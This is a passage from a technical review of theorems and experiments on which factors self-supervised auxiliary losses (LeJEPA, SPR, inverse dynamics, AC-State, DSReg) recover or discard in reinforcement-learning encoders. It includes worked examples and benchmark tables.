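In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved a similar result for a loss without negative examples. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns by matching or predicting representations instead of pixels. LeJEPA is a version that prevents collapse with a penalty called SIGReg, which projects a batch of representations onto random directions and measures how far each projection departs from a standard Gaussian. A constant representation is far from Gaussian, so collapse no longer gives a low loss.

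In the world of the theorem, there are N independent factors with mean 0 and variance 1. Between one observation and the next, they change by the rule

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a factor's successive values. The observation must contain enough information to determine all the factors, but g can otherwise be as complicated as one likes. The encoder has N outputs and minimises the alignment loss

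L(h) = E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖²,

subject to the constraint that its outputs are independent standard Gaussians. Klindt and colleagues prove that the loss is at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and that an encoder reaches this minimum exactly when h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. They checked the proof by computer, taking some standard mathematical results as given.

The rotation can mix the factors, much as the earlier code x + v and x − v mixed position and velocity, but a linear probe still recovers each one exactly. The representation also preserves every distance between states, so a planner that takes the shortest route to a goal would choose the same actions in either set of coordinates.

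### Why straight features cost less than curved ones

The constraint gives each output a variance of 1, so an output whose successive values have correlation r adds 2 − 2r to the loss. The loss is therefore lowest for outputs that are most predictable from one step to the next.

If an output is simply a factor z, its correlation is ρ. At ρ = 0.9, it costs 0.2. Now consider the square of the factor, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, which is (z² − 1)/√2. The rule for z′ gives

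E[z′² − 1 | z] = ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(z² − 1),

so the correlation of this output is ρ², or 0.81, and its cost is 0.38. The same pattern continues for higher powers, once each has been adjusted to be uncorrelated with the lower ones.

| Output | Correlation between steps | Cost at ρ = 0.9 | Cost at ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The factor itself | ρ | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Its adjusted square, or a product of two factors | ρ² | 0.38 | 0.040 |
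| Its adjusted cube | ρ³ | 0.54 | 0.059 |

Any output with a variance of 1 is a combination of such terms, and its loss is the average of their losses, weighted by each term's share of the variance. At ρ = 0.9, an output with 90% of its variance in linear terms and 10% in quadratic terms has a loss of 0.218. Only a purely linear output reaches the minimum of 0.2. Since the outputs must also be uncorrelated with one another, together they form a rotation of the factors.

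This argument uses only the outputs' variances and correlations, so a penalty that controls just these quantities, such as VICReg, would also be enough in a Gaussian world. Klindt and colleagues compared VICReg with SIGReg and a form of InfoNCE on simulated factors mixed by a nonlinear function. With up to 2,048 factors, both SIGReg and VICReg reached a linear R² above 0.999. The factors were not very hard to recover, since linear regression on the raw observations already reached 0.73 to 0.78.

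The contrastive loss did much worse with 64 or more factors. Its R² was between 0.57 and 0.73, below that of the raw observations in every case. Klindt and colleagues blame the loss's similarity score, which shrank to zero for both matching and non-matching pairs and so left no gradient. They kept the score's width fixed and expect that tuning it would help. CURL uses a different score, so it might not fail in the same way. But a loss whose minimum recovers the factors can evidently still train a poor encoder.

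### Other shapes, unequal speeds and imperfect training

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse for factors that are independent, follow the same distribution at every step, and change by a deterministic rule plus independent noise. If every best solution is linear in these factors, the factors must be Gaussian. For other distributions, the most predictable function of a factor is still monotonic in that factor, but not linear.

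Losing exact linear recovery may matter very little in practice. For example, suppose a ball drifts at random along a track between two walls, and its position x is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. The most predictable feature is sin(πx/2), which flattens out near the walls but still has an R² of 0.986 with the true position.

Differences in how fast the factors change can do more damage. Suppose the brightness of the room has a correlation of 0.99 between steps and the ball's position has one of 0.9. Brightness, its adjusted square and the higher-order functions that follow have correlations of 0.99, 0.99² and so on. The tenth is 0.904, so all ten are more predictable than the ball's position. An encoder with two outputs would record brightness and its adjusted square and omit the ball's position. Klindt and colleagues observed this kind of substitution in an experiment. In general,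 recovering every factor requires the fastest to change less than twice as fast as the slowest. A factor that stays fixed throughout an episode, such as the colour of the walls, is the extreme case, because every function of it is perfectly predictable.

The theorem requires each factor to change independently of the others. Even a rolling ball violates this assumption, because its next position depends on its velocity. This is a serious restriction, because position and velocity are among the factors that auxiliary losses supposedly help agents recover.

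Training never reaches the exact minimum, so Klindt and colleagues also bound the error of an imperfect encoder. Let δ be the amount by which the alignment loss exceeds the best value for outputs with the same total variance, and let ε measure how far the outputs are from being uncorrelated with variance 1. Then some rotation Q satisfies

E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / [2ρ(1 − ρ)].

Each factor has a variance of 1. If ε is zero and δ is 0.009, the bound is 0.05 at ρ = 0.9 but 0.66 at ρ = 0.99. Successive video frames are often nearly identical, and the loss must then be extremely close to its minimum before the bound guarantees much. An encoder can still do far better than the bound.

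### A robot arm with random and purposeful data

The test most relevant to reinforcement learning uses Reacher, a simulated arm from the DeepMind Control Suite with a shoulder and a wrist joint. Klindt and colleagues trained a convolutional encoder with two outputs on 100,000 pairs of images. In one version, they drew the joint angles from the theorem's Gaussian world and rendered the arm in those poses. In the other, the pairs came from 10,000 episodes in which a trained SAC agent controlled the arm. They tuned the weight of the Gaussian penalty for each version.

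With Gaussian poses, R² rose from 0.67 at ρ = 0.3 to 0.95 at ρ = 0.9 and above, both for predicting the angles from the representation and for predicting the representation from the angles. The table shows the results for the agent's data, where the images in a pair were a fixed number of frames apart.

| Frames apart | Correlation, shoulder | Correlation, wrist | Representation from angles, R² | Shoulder from representation, R² | Wrist from representation, R² |
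|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.999 | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.997 | 0.991 | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.981 | 0.963 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.915 | 0.863 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

Klindt and colleagues emphasise that the total R², which measures how much of the representation is a linear function of the angles, never exceeds 0.5. A linear probe instead predicts the angles from the representation, and at a gap of eight frames it recovered the two joints with R² values of 0.80 and 0.78. The angles were harder to decode with purposeful data than with Gaussian data, but at the best gap the loss was much smaller than the drop in total R² from 0.95 to 0.5 suggests.

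The trained agent's data break several assumptions. An agent that moves efficiently towards a target visits some poses far more often than others, and the wrist spent much of its time near two positions. The joints also moved at different speeds. At a gap of four frames, the shoulder's squared correlation (0.994) is higher than the wrist's correlation (0.991), so if the angles were Gaussian, the encoder would record the square of the shoulder angle before the wrist angle. At 64 frames, the wrist's correlation is higher (0.863 against 0.837), and the wrist is much easier to decode, consistent with this ordering. The match is only approximate because the angles are not Gaussian.

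Two details of the experiment may exaggerate the effect. First, the recorded shoulder angle was more than half a turn from zero in 13.6% of the agent's data, compared with fewer than 0.2% of the Gaussian samples. A full turn leaves the image unchanged, so no encoder could tell such an angle from its equivalent within half a turn of zero. Second, both encoders were tested on images of Gaussian poses, so the one trained on the agent's data faced unfamiliar poses.

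Klindt and colleagues advise experimenters to collect data with exploration that resembles a random walk, equally fast in every direction of the latent space. This may be difficult because an experimenter who doesn't know the factors cannot easily tell whether exploration is even across them, and an agent's behaviour becomes less random as it learns the task. The experiment also did not test this advice, because it placed the arm directly in Gaussian poses instead of using an exploration policy.

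Changing the penalty might help instead. The angles of a two-joint arm form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, because each angle returns to its starting point after a full turn. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) shows that the Gaussian is not always the only suitable distribution for such spaces, and recommends matching the target distribution to the geometry of the factors.

### From a rotation to single factors

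A representation that recovers the factors only up to a rotation passes a linear probe, but each of its coordinates can still mix every factor. If the factors are independent standard Gaussians, more data of the same kind cannot remove the mixing, because rotating them does not change their distribution. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a household robot that must slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one coordinate mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, changing that coordinate affects both.

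The DSReg method uses a different source of evidence, namely which parts of the observation each factor affects. The dependency Jacobian is a table with a row for each observed variable, such as a pixel, and a column for each factor. Each entry is the rate at which the row's variable changes with the column's factor. A factor's "footprint" is the set of observed variables it affects in at least some states. The main assumption, Structural Diversity, is that no two factors have the same footprint.

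Suppose the cup's position affects observed variables 1 and 2, and the knife's position affects 2 and 3. The table of which positions affect which variables then has four active entries. If a rotation mixes the two positions equally, each new coordinate affects all three variables, and the table has six active entries. DSReg searches for the rotation with the fewest active entries, which in this example separates the cup's position from the knife's.

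The general proof uses the same idea. A mixed coordinate affects everything that any of its factors affects, unless their effects cancel exactly. Replacing each mixed coordinate with one of the factors it contains, using each factor only once, therefore cannot increase the number of active entries. It must reduce that number if no two factors have the same footprint, meaning the set of things a factor affects. The rotation with the fewest active entries therefore recovers every factor separately, except for order and sign. Footprints may overlap, and one may contain another, as when a lamp affects the whole scene and a cup affects only part of it. Earlier proofs based on sparsity excluded cases where one footprint contains another.

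In practice, DSReg doesn't know the Jacobian. It picks a sample of observations and, around each one, fits a linear regression that predicts nearby observations from their representations. It then chooses the rotation R that minimises

(1/m) Σₐ ‖BₐRᵀ‖₁,

where Bₐ is the matrix from the a-th of m regressions and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. This sum is easier to minimise than the number of active entries. For a variable that depends on one factor with strength 1, the entries (1, 0) add up to 1, while an equal mixture gives (0.71, 0.71), which adds up to 1.41. The method needs no labels or decoder and can work on an encoder that has already finished training.

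On a version of the rendered-image dataset 3DShapes with factors adjusted to be Gaussian, the rotation raised the average correlation between each factor and its best-matching coordinate from 0.64 to 0.92. A linear probe that uses all the coordinates did equally well before and after, because the rotation discards no information.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether separating the factors helps modules that can use only a few coordinates. In six tests, the starting representation was an exact random rotation of the true factors. These tests covered image editing in three environments, control with a sparse model learned from few examples, prediction of the next few states, and detection of physically implausible changes. DSReg improved the results in all six. In three further tests, which used encoders trained on pixels, DSReg did better in every run.

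These gains may not carry over to an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent. The modules could use only a few coordinates, whereas a policy network can undo the rotation in its first layer. TED, which also separates factors, helped agents adapt to new colours, but it changed both what the encoder learned and how the coordinates mixed the factors.

Structural Diversity is also harder to satisfy in raw pixels than in the example of the cup and the knife. If a ball can roll anywhere in an arena, its horizontal and vertical coordinates each affect every pixel of the floor at some point, so their footprints are identical. Two balls that roam the same arena also have identical footprints. DSReg allows a fixed transformation of the image before the regressions, which might separate such factors, but someone has to choose a suitable one. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that footprints alone cannot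 separate factors with identical footprints, although they suspect that this may not happen in the real world.

### Crops, hidden factors, actions, rewards and small encoders

CURL and SPR differ from LeJEPA in ways that matter to the proof. CURL matches two crops of the same frames, so both have the same true state and ρ is 1. Every function of the state that the crops leave unchanged then has zero alignment loss, so linear features no longer have an advantage over nonlinear ones. SPR does compare different moments, but it has no penalty that rules out a constant representation, and its nonlinear transition model could absorb a distortion in the encoder. Klindt and colleagues found in a small simulation that adding a nonlinear predictor to LeJEPA hardly changed recovery (an R² of 0.988 against 0.989), but they have not proved that this holds in general.

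The theorem also assumes that one observation determines every factor, which excludes hidden factors unless the encoder receives enough frames to infer them. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Ontic State Recovery Through Prediction*, consider the more general problem of recovering a system's state by predicting some measurements from others. They define the state as the system's responses to all the measurements one might make, and prove that

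prediction error ≤ recovery error ≤ ω(2 × prediction error).

Here both errors are the lowest achievable with a given encoder, and ω(r) is the largest difference between two states whose target measurements differ by at most r. If two balls of different mass give the same target measurements, ω(0) is above zero, and even perfect predictions do not guarantee that the encoder recovers the mass. This agrees with the experiments on hidden factors, where the results depended heavily on the choice of target.

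Klindt and colleagues leave actions out of the alignment loss and do not prove that a model can learn the effects of actions. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) extends their result to Gaussian states that respond to actions. Under the paper's conditions, a LeJEPA-style predictive loss recovers both the states and the effects of actions, up to a rotation. One condition concerns how clearly the dynamics separate linear features from the rest, and another requires actions to vary enough in any given state. An agent that always pushes left in some state never observes what pushing right would do there. As a policy settles on certain actions, this variation is likely to shrink, and predictions about untried actions can become less accurate.

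Measurements of some factors can make recovery easier to prove. In *Back to Parsimonious Latents*, Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026) prove that their action-conditioned model can recover a robot's physical state up to scaling, mixing and a constant shift. But their method trains part of the representation to match readings from the robot's own sensors, such as joint positions, and an agent that sees only images has no such readings.

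None of these theorems includes the reinforcement-learning loss, which can move the encoder away from the minimum of the auxiliary loss. At ρ = 0.99, replacing a factor with its adjusted square raises the alignment loss by only 0.02, and even a weak gradient from the reward could outweigh that. Using the square might help the agent, for instance if the reward depends on the squared distance to a goal. The bound for imperfect encoders still applies in a Gaussian world, but it guarantees little unless the alignment loss stays very close to its minimum.

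The theorem also assumes that the encoder has exactly as many outputs as the world has factors. When Klindt and colleagues gave it fewer, it preserved some directions of the latent space almost perfectly and lost the rest. With eight factors and four outputs, it would recover about half of the total variance. If all the factors change at the same speed, the loss is the same whichever directions the encoder keeps. If the speeds differ, the loss is lowest when the encoder keeps the slowest directions, whether or not the agent needs them for its task.

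## Proofs about which factors the losses keep or discard

An encoder with fewer outputs than its environment has factors cannot record all of them, and which ones it leaves out depends on the loss. Several proofs show which factors it keeps. They cover self-prediction with a stop-gradient, inverse dynamics and the effect of actions, which most theorems on linear identifiability leave out. Nearly all of these proofs assume that the environment has finitely many states.

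### Why self-prediction need not collapse

A constant representation gives SPR a perfect score. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, explain how training can avoid it anyway. In their simplified setting the policy is fixed, and the encoder is a table Φ that assigns k numbers, φ(x), to each state x. A matrix M predicts the numbers of the next state y:

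L = E‖Mᵀφ(x) − sg(φ(y))‖²,

where sg marks the stop-gradient. The proof assumes that M is always the best predictor for the current table, as it would be if it learned much faster than the encoder.

Write e for the prediction error, Mᵀφ(x) − φ(y). The errors of a best linear predictor are uncorrelated with its inputs, so E[φ(x)eᵀ] = 0. If x is a vector with a 1 for the current state and 0 elsewhere, then φ(x) = Φᵀx, and training changes the table at the rate

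dΦ/dt = −2E[x eᵀ]Mᵀ.

Multiplying by Φᵀ turns the expectation into E[φ(x)eᵀ], which is zero, so the matrix ΦᵀΦ never changes. This matrix determines the lengths of the columns of Φ and the angles between them, so training can only rotate the columns together and cannot shrink them to zero or merge them into one.

Both conditions matter. Tang and colleagues simulated 100 random environments with two columns that started at right angles. The columns began to align when they let the gradient flow through the target or added noise to the predictor. SPR's transition model is a network that may lag behind the encoder, so the proof shows how SPR could avoid collapse but does not guarantee that it will.

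With three more assumptions, the same analysis shows what the encoder learns. The columns must start at right angles with length 1, all states must be equally common, and a move from x to y must be as likely as a move from y to x. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy. An eigenvector of P is a feature whose expected next value is a fixed multiple λ, the eigenvalue, of its present value. Tang and colleagues prove that training never lowers

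f(Φ) = Tr[(ΦᵀPΦ)ᵀ(ΦᵀPΦ)].

If the columns are eigenvectors, f equals the sum of their squared eigenvalues. It is therefore largest when the columns are the k features most predictable from one step to the next.

One of those features, the constant feature, is useless because it has the same value in every state. It is an eigenvector of every transition matrix, and its eigenvalue of 1 is the highest possible. An encoder with a single output could therefore satisfy the theorem by learning only this feature, but it would then collapse, giving every state the same representation. Larger encoders can waste one output on it.

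Training may also fail to reach the maximum of f. In an example from Tang and colleagues, the environment switches between two states 90% of the time, so the transition matrix has eigenvalues 1 and −0.8. A one-number code that starts near the second eigenvector cannot reach the first, because f would have to fall from about 0.64 to 0 on the way.

### A slow background and a useful position

Suppose an agent is in either the left or the right half of a room, and the background is either light or dark. The two factors change independently. At each step, the agent has a 5% chance of changing sides, and the background has a 0.5% chance of changing. If each factor takes the values −1 and 1, the correlation between consecutive steps is 0.9 for the position and 0.99 for the background.

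This environment has four equally common states and meets all of the assumptions above. Its eigenvalues are the products of the eigenvalues of the two separate factors. To exclude the useless constant feature, require the code to average zero across the states. Three features remain:

| Feature | Eigenvalue | Squared eigenvalue | Error of the best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.020 |
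| Position | 0.90 | 0.810 | 0.190 |
| Background × position | 0.891 | 0.794 | 0.206 |

An encoder with one output ends up recording only the background. If it starts with an equal mixture of background and position, the best predictor multiplies the code by 0.945, so f is 0.893. f keeps rising as the code rotates towards the background, until the position has disappeared from the code.

Now let the reward be 1 on the right and −1 on the left. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the expected total reward is 1/(1 − 0.9 · 0.9), or about 5.3, on the right and −5.3 on the left. The background doesn't indicate which side the agent is on, so the best value estimate from this code is zero everywhere. The encoder is therefore no use for the task, even though it has avoided collapse and predicts its own output almost perfectly.

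*When does Self-Prediction help?* (Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result. If an irrelevant process has enough features that are more predictable than anything relevant to the reward, the leading k features represent nothing about the reward except its average. As with LeJEPA, adding a few outputs may not help, because they can encode further functions of the irrelevant process.

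This failure occurs with self-prediction alone, but an agent also has a reinforcement-learning loss. Voelcker and colleagues show that if the reward depends on no more than k eigenvectors, the sum of the two losses has a stationary point with no error in the value function. In the example, that point is a code that records only the position. The current position is enough to predict the next one as accurately as possible, so the self-prediction gradient is zero there and doesn't interfere with the value loss.

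The proof does not show that training reaches this point. With self-prediction alone, the point is unstable because any trace of the background in the code grows. The value loss has to counteract that growth, and whether it does depends on the loss weights and on how informative the reward is.

Voelcker and colleagues argue that reconstruction combines less well with the value loss. A linear encoder trained to predict the next observation learns the leading singular vectors of P, the features that best account for differences between the states' next-step probabilities. These are the best features when nothing is known about the reward, so reconstruction is the better loss for an encoder that learns without rewards. But if the reward depends on other features, the reconstruction gradient pulls the encoder away from them even when the value function is already correct.

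This contrast arises only when the dynamics are asymmetric. In the room with the changing background, the singular vectors and eigenvectors coincide, and a representation that encodes only position is a stationary point of both losses.

### Predictions that depend on the action

SPR's transition model also receives the agent's action, which the analysis so far has left out. Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, give each action its own prediction matrix. They assume that the agent chooses all actions equally often, and that the actions' transition matrices are symmetric and share their eigenvectors. Without actions, the best encoder ranks features by the square of their average eigenvalue. With actions, it ranks them by the average of the squares:

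average of λₐ² = (average of λₐ)² + variance of λₐ,

where λₐ is a feature's eigenvalue under action a. Conditioning on the action therefore favours features that behave differently under different actions.

Suppose the agent in the room can now choose between "stay", which leaves it on the same side 95% of the time, and "switch", which moves it to the other side 95% of the time. The position has an eigenvalue of 0.9 under "stay" and −0.9 under "switch". If the agent picks each action half the time, the eigenvalues average to zero, because the current side doesn't predict the next one unless the action is known. A loss that ignores actions therefore gives the encoder no reason to record the position, while under a loss that includes them the position scores 0.81 (0.9 squared).

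But the background still scores 0.980 because its eigenvalue is 0.99 under both actions. An encoder with two useful outputs would keep both factors, while one with a single output would again keep only the background. Conditioning on actions therefore helps the encoder capture factors the agent controls, but it doesn't make the encoder discard the others.

Khetarpal and colleagues also constructed a loss that ranks features by the variance alone. In the example, it scores the position 0.81 and the background zero. But this loss is a poor basis for reinforcement learning because it also drops uncontrollable features that determine the reward. In experiments on small grid worlds and classic control tasks, with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, the ordinary action-conditioned loss did best overall.

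### Which information is enough for control

Another group of proofs starts from mutual information and asks whether a representation that maximises some quantity must be sufficient for optimal control. Rakelly and colleagues compare three such quantities:

- forward information, I(Zₜ₊₁; Zₜ, Aₜ);
- state-only information, I(Zₜ₊ₖ; Zₜ), which leaves out the action;
- inverse information, I(Aₜ; Zₜ₊ₖ | Zₜ), which is high if the representations before and after reveal the action.

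Only maximizing forward information, the information a representation carries about its own future, is guaranteed to preserve the optimal action values for every reward function that depends on the state. The proof first shows that a representation that maximizes this information also maximizes information about future rewards. Given the representation and the action, the full state then adds nothing to the prediction of the total reward, so the optimal action values are the same whether they are computed from the representation or the full state.

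The counterexample for state-only information has four states. From s₀ or s₃, the agent moves to s₁ or s₂, and from there back to s₀ or s₃. Only s₂ gives a reward, and the action that leads to it from s₀ is the opposite of the one that leads to it from s₃. Consider an encoder that merges s₀ and s₃. If the agent acts at random and visits the four states equally often, the quantities work out as follows:

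| Representation | State-only information | Forward information | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four states separate | 2 − 1 = 1 bit | 2 − 0 = 2 bits | 1.0 |
| s₀ and s₃ merged | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit | 0.5 |

Merging the states lowers both the representation's entropy and the uncertainty about what comes next by half a bit, so state-only information stays the same. But the agent can no longer tell which action leads to the reward. Forward information falls by a full bit, so an encoder that merges the states does not maximise it.

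For inverse information, the counterexample merges two states that need different actions. Different actions from these states never lead to the same next state, so the action can always be inferred from the next state alone, and distinguishing the merged states would not improve the inference. Predicting the immediate reward as well doesn't separate them if both have the same immediate reward. The return again falls from 1.0 to 0.5.

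The sufficiency guarantee applies to encoders that maximize forward information, which a small encoder may be unable to do. In the room, a one-bit code that records the background has 0.955 bits of forward information, and one that records the position has 0.714. The best one-bit code under this objective therefore discards position, the only factor that matters. Rakelly and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem that forward information rewards encoding anything predictable, whether or not the task requires it.

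Experiments on *catcher*, a game in which a paddle must catch a falling fruit, tested the predictions. Encoders were trained on 50,000 steps of random play and frozen, and a SAC agent was then trained on each. With the inverse loss, agents learned more slowly and ended with lower returns, and a decoder located the fruit poorly from the encoder's output. This fits the theory, because the inverse loss can discard factors the agent cannot control, such as the fruit's position.

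In another version of the game, a gripper had to be open to catch the fruit. Since the latest action alone sets the gripper, its present state does not help predict its future state. A decoder using the state-only encoder's output could tell whether the gripper was open with only about chance accuracy, and the agent did worse. The forward loss did at least as well as learning from reward alone in both games.

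The gap between the forward loss and the others widened when the background also contained ten randomly coloured circles, drawn afresh at every step. However, these circles are an easy test for the forward loss because it can discard unpredictable noise.

The researchers froze all of these encoders before the agents saw any reward. Training the encoders on reward could have led them to record the fruit or the gripper after all.

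### When self-prediction needs reward prediction

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, work out what reward adds to self-prediction. They describe a perfect encoder by the conditions it meets:

- **Value:** situations with the same representation have the same optimal action values.
- **Self-prediction:** the representation and action predict the distribution of the next representation as well as the full history does.
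- **Reward:** the representation and action predict the expected reward as well as the full history does.
- **Observation:** the representation and action predict the next observation as well as the full history does.

A constant representation and a code that records only the room's background both meet the self-prediction condition but not the reward condition. A code that records only the position meets the value, self-prediction and reward conditions, but not the observation condition, because it cannot predict the background.

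An encoder that meets both the self-prediction and reward conditions also meets the value condition, so it keeps enough information for optimal control. Inverse dynamics with reward prediction lacks this guarantee. Self-prediction makes the difference by carrying information about later rewards back to earlier states. If two states have the same immediate reward but lead to different rewards later, their next representations must differ, so the encoder has to distinguish the two states to predict those representations.

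An agent may not need a separate reward-prediction loss. Ni and colleagues prove that if the encoder meets the self-prediction condition and a Q network computes the optimal values from it, one can recover the expected reward as

R(z, a) = Q(z, a) − γ · E[maxₐ′ Q(z′, a′)].

For example, if an action's value is 5, the best value at the next step averages 4, and γ is 0.9, the expected reward must be 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. SPR belongs in this category. An encoder trained before any rewards are available, or not trained by the Q network's gradient, needs reward prediction to get the same guarantee.

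These results describe agents that have already learned the optimal values. Early in training the Q network's estimates are poor, so explicit reward prediction might still help. The conditions also don't require a small representation, since a code for both position and background meets all four.

The theory and the losses in use also differ when outcomes are random. The condition concerns the whole distribution of the next representation, but a squared error trains the model to predict only its average. Suppose one push always takes a ball to the middle of the arena, while another takes it to the left or right edge with equal probability. The average position is the same, so an encoder could merge situations that lead to these two outcomes without raising the prediction error. Ni and colleagues note that random augmentation and noisy distractors also make the next representation unpredictable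 in this way. The resting points of the squared error are guaranteed to predict the average correctly only if training uses a stop-gradient.

### Factors that the agent can control

One way to discard a predictable background is to keep only what the agent's actions affect. One-step inverse dynamics, which learns to predict the action from two successive observations, is meant to do this, but it can keep too little. For example, on a circular track with nine positions, where every action moves the agent one place clockwise or anticlockwise, an encoder could label the positions 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 in order. Any two successive labels determine the direction of the move, so this encoding is enough to predict the action perfectly, even though it gives positions three places apart the same label.

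The confusion becomes apparent over several moves. From position 6, three clockwise moves lead to position 0 and three anticlockwise moves lead to position 3. Both positions have the label 0, so a network that has to infer the direction of the first move can only guess.

Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, turned this idea into a method called AC-State. It minimises

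L = −ln p(aₜ | f(xₜ), f(xₜ₊ₖ), k),

where f is the encoder and k is a random number of steps up to a maximum K. Among the encoders with the lowest loss, AC-State looks for the one with the fewest distinct outputs. Without that restriction, an encoder that copied the whole image would do just as well.

The proof divides the state into a controllable part s and a part e that neither affects s nor responds to actions. It assumes that s has finitely many values and changes deterministically, that the agent can reach any value of s from any other in at most D steps, and that each observation determines both parts. The policy that collects the data must try every action and must not depend on e. Under these assumptions, e does not help infer the action, so the smallest encoder drops it. Lamb and colleagues then argue that any two values of s lead to different inferences at some k up to D, which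 would force the encoder to keep them apart.

In a test on a real robot arm that moved between nine positions, AC-State recovered all nine. A one-step inverse model merged the three positions in the middle row, as the theory predicts, and an autoencoder merged positions that looked alike.

The last step of the proof contains an error, which Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, exposed with a four-state example. Any state is reachable from any other within three steps, and actions make a difference only in state a. The agent can then be in the following states:

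| Steps after a | Possible states |
|---|---|
| 1 | b, d |
| 2 | a, c |
| 3 | a, b, d |
| 4 | a, b, c, d |

The network is given k, and for any k up to 3, states c and d are never both possible. It can therefore merge them without increasing its loss. But after four steps, the agent's choices determine whether it is in c or d, so the encoder has discarded a distinction the agent can control.

Levine and colleagues prove that K = 2D² + D is enough if the two states are ever possible at the same time. For D = 3, that means 21 steps instead of 3. Some environments need a K that grows with the square of D. In a periodic environment, two states may never be possible at the same time, and then no K is large enough.

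Their solution adds a second loss that trains a model to predict the next code from the current code and the action. This is a form of self-prediction, and the inverse loss prevents collapse. Together, the two losses guarantee that the best and smallest encoder recovers a complete controllable state if K is large enough and the other assumptions hold.

Those assumptions exclude most robot control. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), for example, works outside them. It uses one-step inverse dynamics with continuous states and actions, and states that the AC-State guarantee does not apply. Even where the guarantee applies, a perfect controllable state would omit the fruit in *catcher*, because the fruit's fall does not affect how the paddle moves.

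### Experiments with distractors

Voelcker and colleagues tested their predictions with DQN agents on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, using 30 runs per comparison. Self-prediction beat reconstruction on three of the five games when each was added to the DQN loss. When the auxiliary loss alone trained the encoder, reconstruction was clearly better, and self-prediction failed to learn useful features on several games. Both results agree with the theory.

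The tests with distractors gave the theory less support. When the researchers added channels of random noise to the observations, self-prediction had a small advantage on some games. They then added two copies of the game *Freeway*, played with random actions. These copies have predictable structure, and they stopped some agents from learning at all. The theory suggested that self-prediction would work better than reconstruction with these copies, but neither loss had a clear advantage. The experiment compared scores, so it does not show which features the encoders learned.

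Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024), in *Policy-shaped prediction*, designed a harder test for agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will change. They placed simulated robots in front of a background that shows one of 2,500 grids of coloured squares. The time step and the agent's previous action determine which grid appears, so the background is complicated and entirely predictable, but useless to the agent. The table gives average scores over three runs.

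| Agent | Cheetah, normal | Cheetah, predictable background | Hopper, normal | Hopper, predictable background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 521 | 158 | 867 | 5 |
| DreamerPro | 908 | 40 | 890 | 4 |
| Task Informed Abstractions | 774 | 200 | 298 | 1 |
| Denoised MDP | 763 | 7 | 898 | 2 |
| DrQ-v2 | 736 | 565 | 753 | 210 |
| Policy-shaped prediction | 712 | 383 | 866 | 129 |

DreamerV3 trains its world model partly by reconstructing images. Its reconstructions reproduced the coloured squares accurately but blurred the cheetah or left it out, which is direct evidence that the model used its capacity on the background. DreamerPro matches representations to learned prototypes instead of reconstructing images, but it still lost 96% of its score on the cheetah task.

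Denoised MDP, which is designed to separate what the agent controls from what it doesn't, did even worse. The background in this environment depends on the agent's actions, so testing for controllability does not filter it out as irrelevant. Inverse dynamics would probably have a similar weakness, because the background reveals part of the previous action.

DrQ-v2 has no world model and trains its encoder through the value function. It kept 77% of its score on the cheetah task, which suggests that a gradient from the reward protects relevant factors. Its results on the hopper task varied too much between runs to support further conclusions. CURL and SPR also use the reward to train their encoders, so they may be less vulnerable than the Dreamer agents, but Hutson and colleagues did not test them.

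Policy-shaped prediction modifies DreamerV3 to give more weight to reconstructing objects whose pixels influence the agent's choice of action. It also penalises the image encoder for recording the previous action, which the world model already receives. On the cheetah task, the penalty alone raised DreamerV3's score from 158 to 324, so the object weighting contributed less to the gain than the penalty did.

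In *Make the Pertinent Salient*, Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024) trained a Dreamer agent to reconstruct only the pixels belonging to the robot and other relevant objects, although it still received the full image with moving scenes in the background. When the simulator supplied exact outlines of these objects, the agent performed as well as one trained without distractions. The encoder could evidently ignore the background once the loss no longer rewarded encoding it. But someone had to specify which objects were relevant, and a purely self-supervised loss does not include that information.

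## Evidence on whether the policy uses what is encoded

A policy may ignore a factor that a probe can decode. The probe learns to predict the factor, so it finds whatever trace of it the representation contains. The policy learns to earn reward, so it comes to depend on the factor only if doing so raises the reward and it learns this during training.

### Checks on the probe

Before testing whether the policy uses a factor, an experimenter has to know that a probe's success in predicting it reflects what the encoder learned, not what the probe learned in training. A control task can check this. For example, the experimenter labels each arena layout by coin toss, then trains the same type of probe to predict these labels in new frames from the same layouts. The labels are random, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with each layout. If the probe predicts the ball's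 mass with 90% accuracy but also predicts the coin-toss labels with 85% accuracy, its success with mass is weak evidence that the encoder learned mass.

A random-encoder baseline, such as the untrained network in the Atari study by Anand and colleagues, tests whether training the encoder made any difference.

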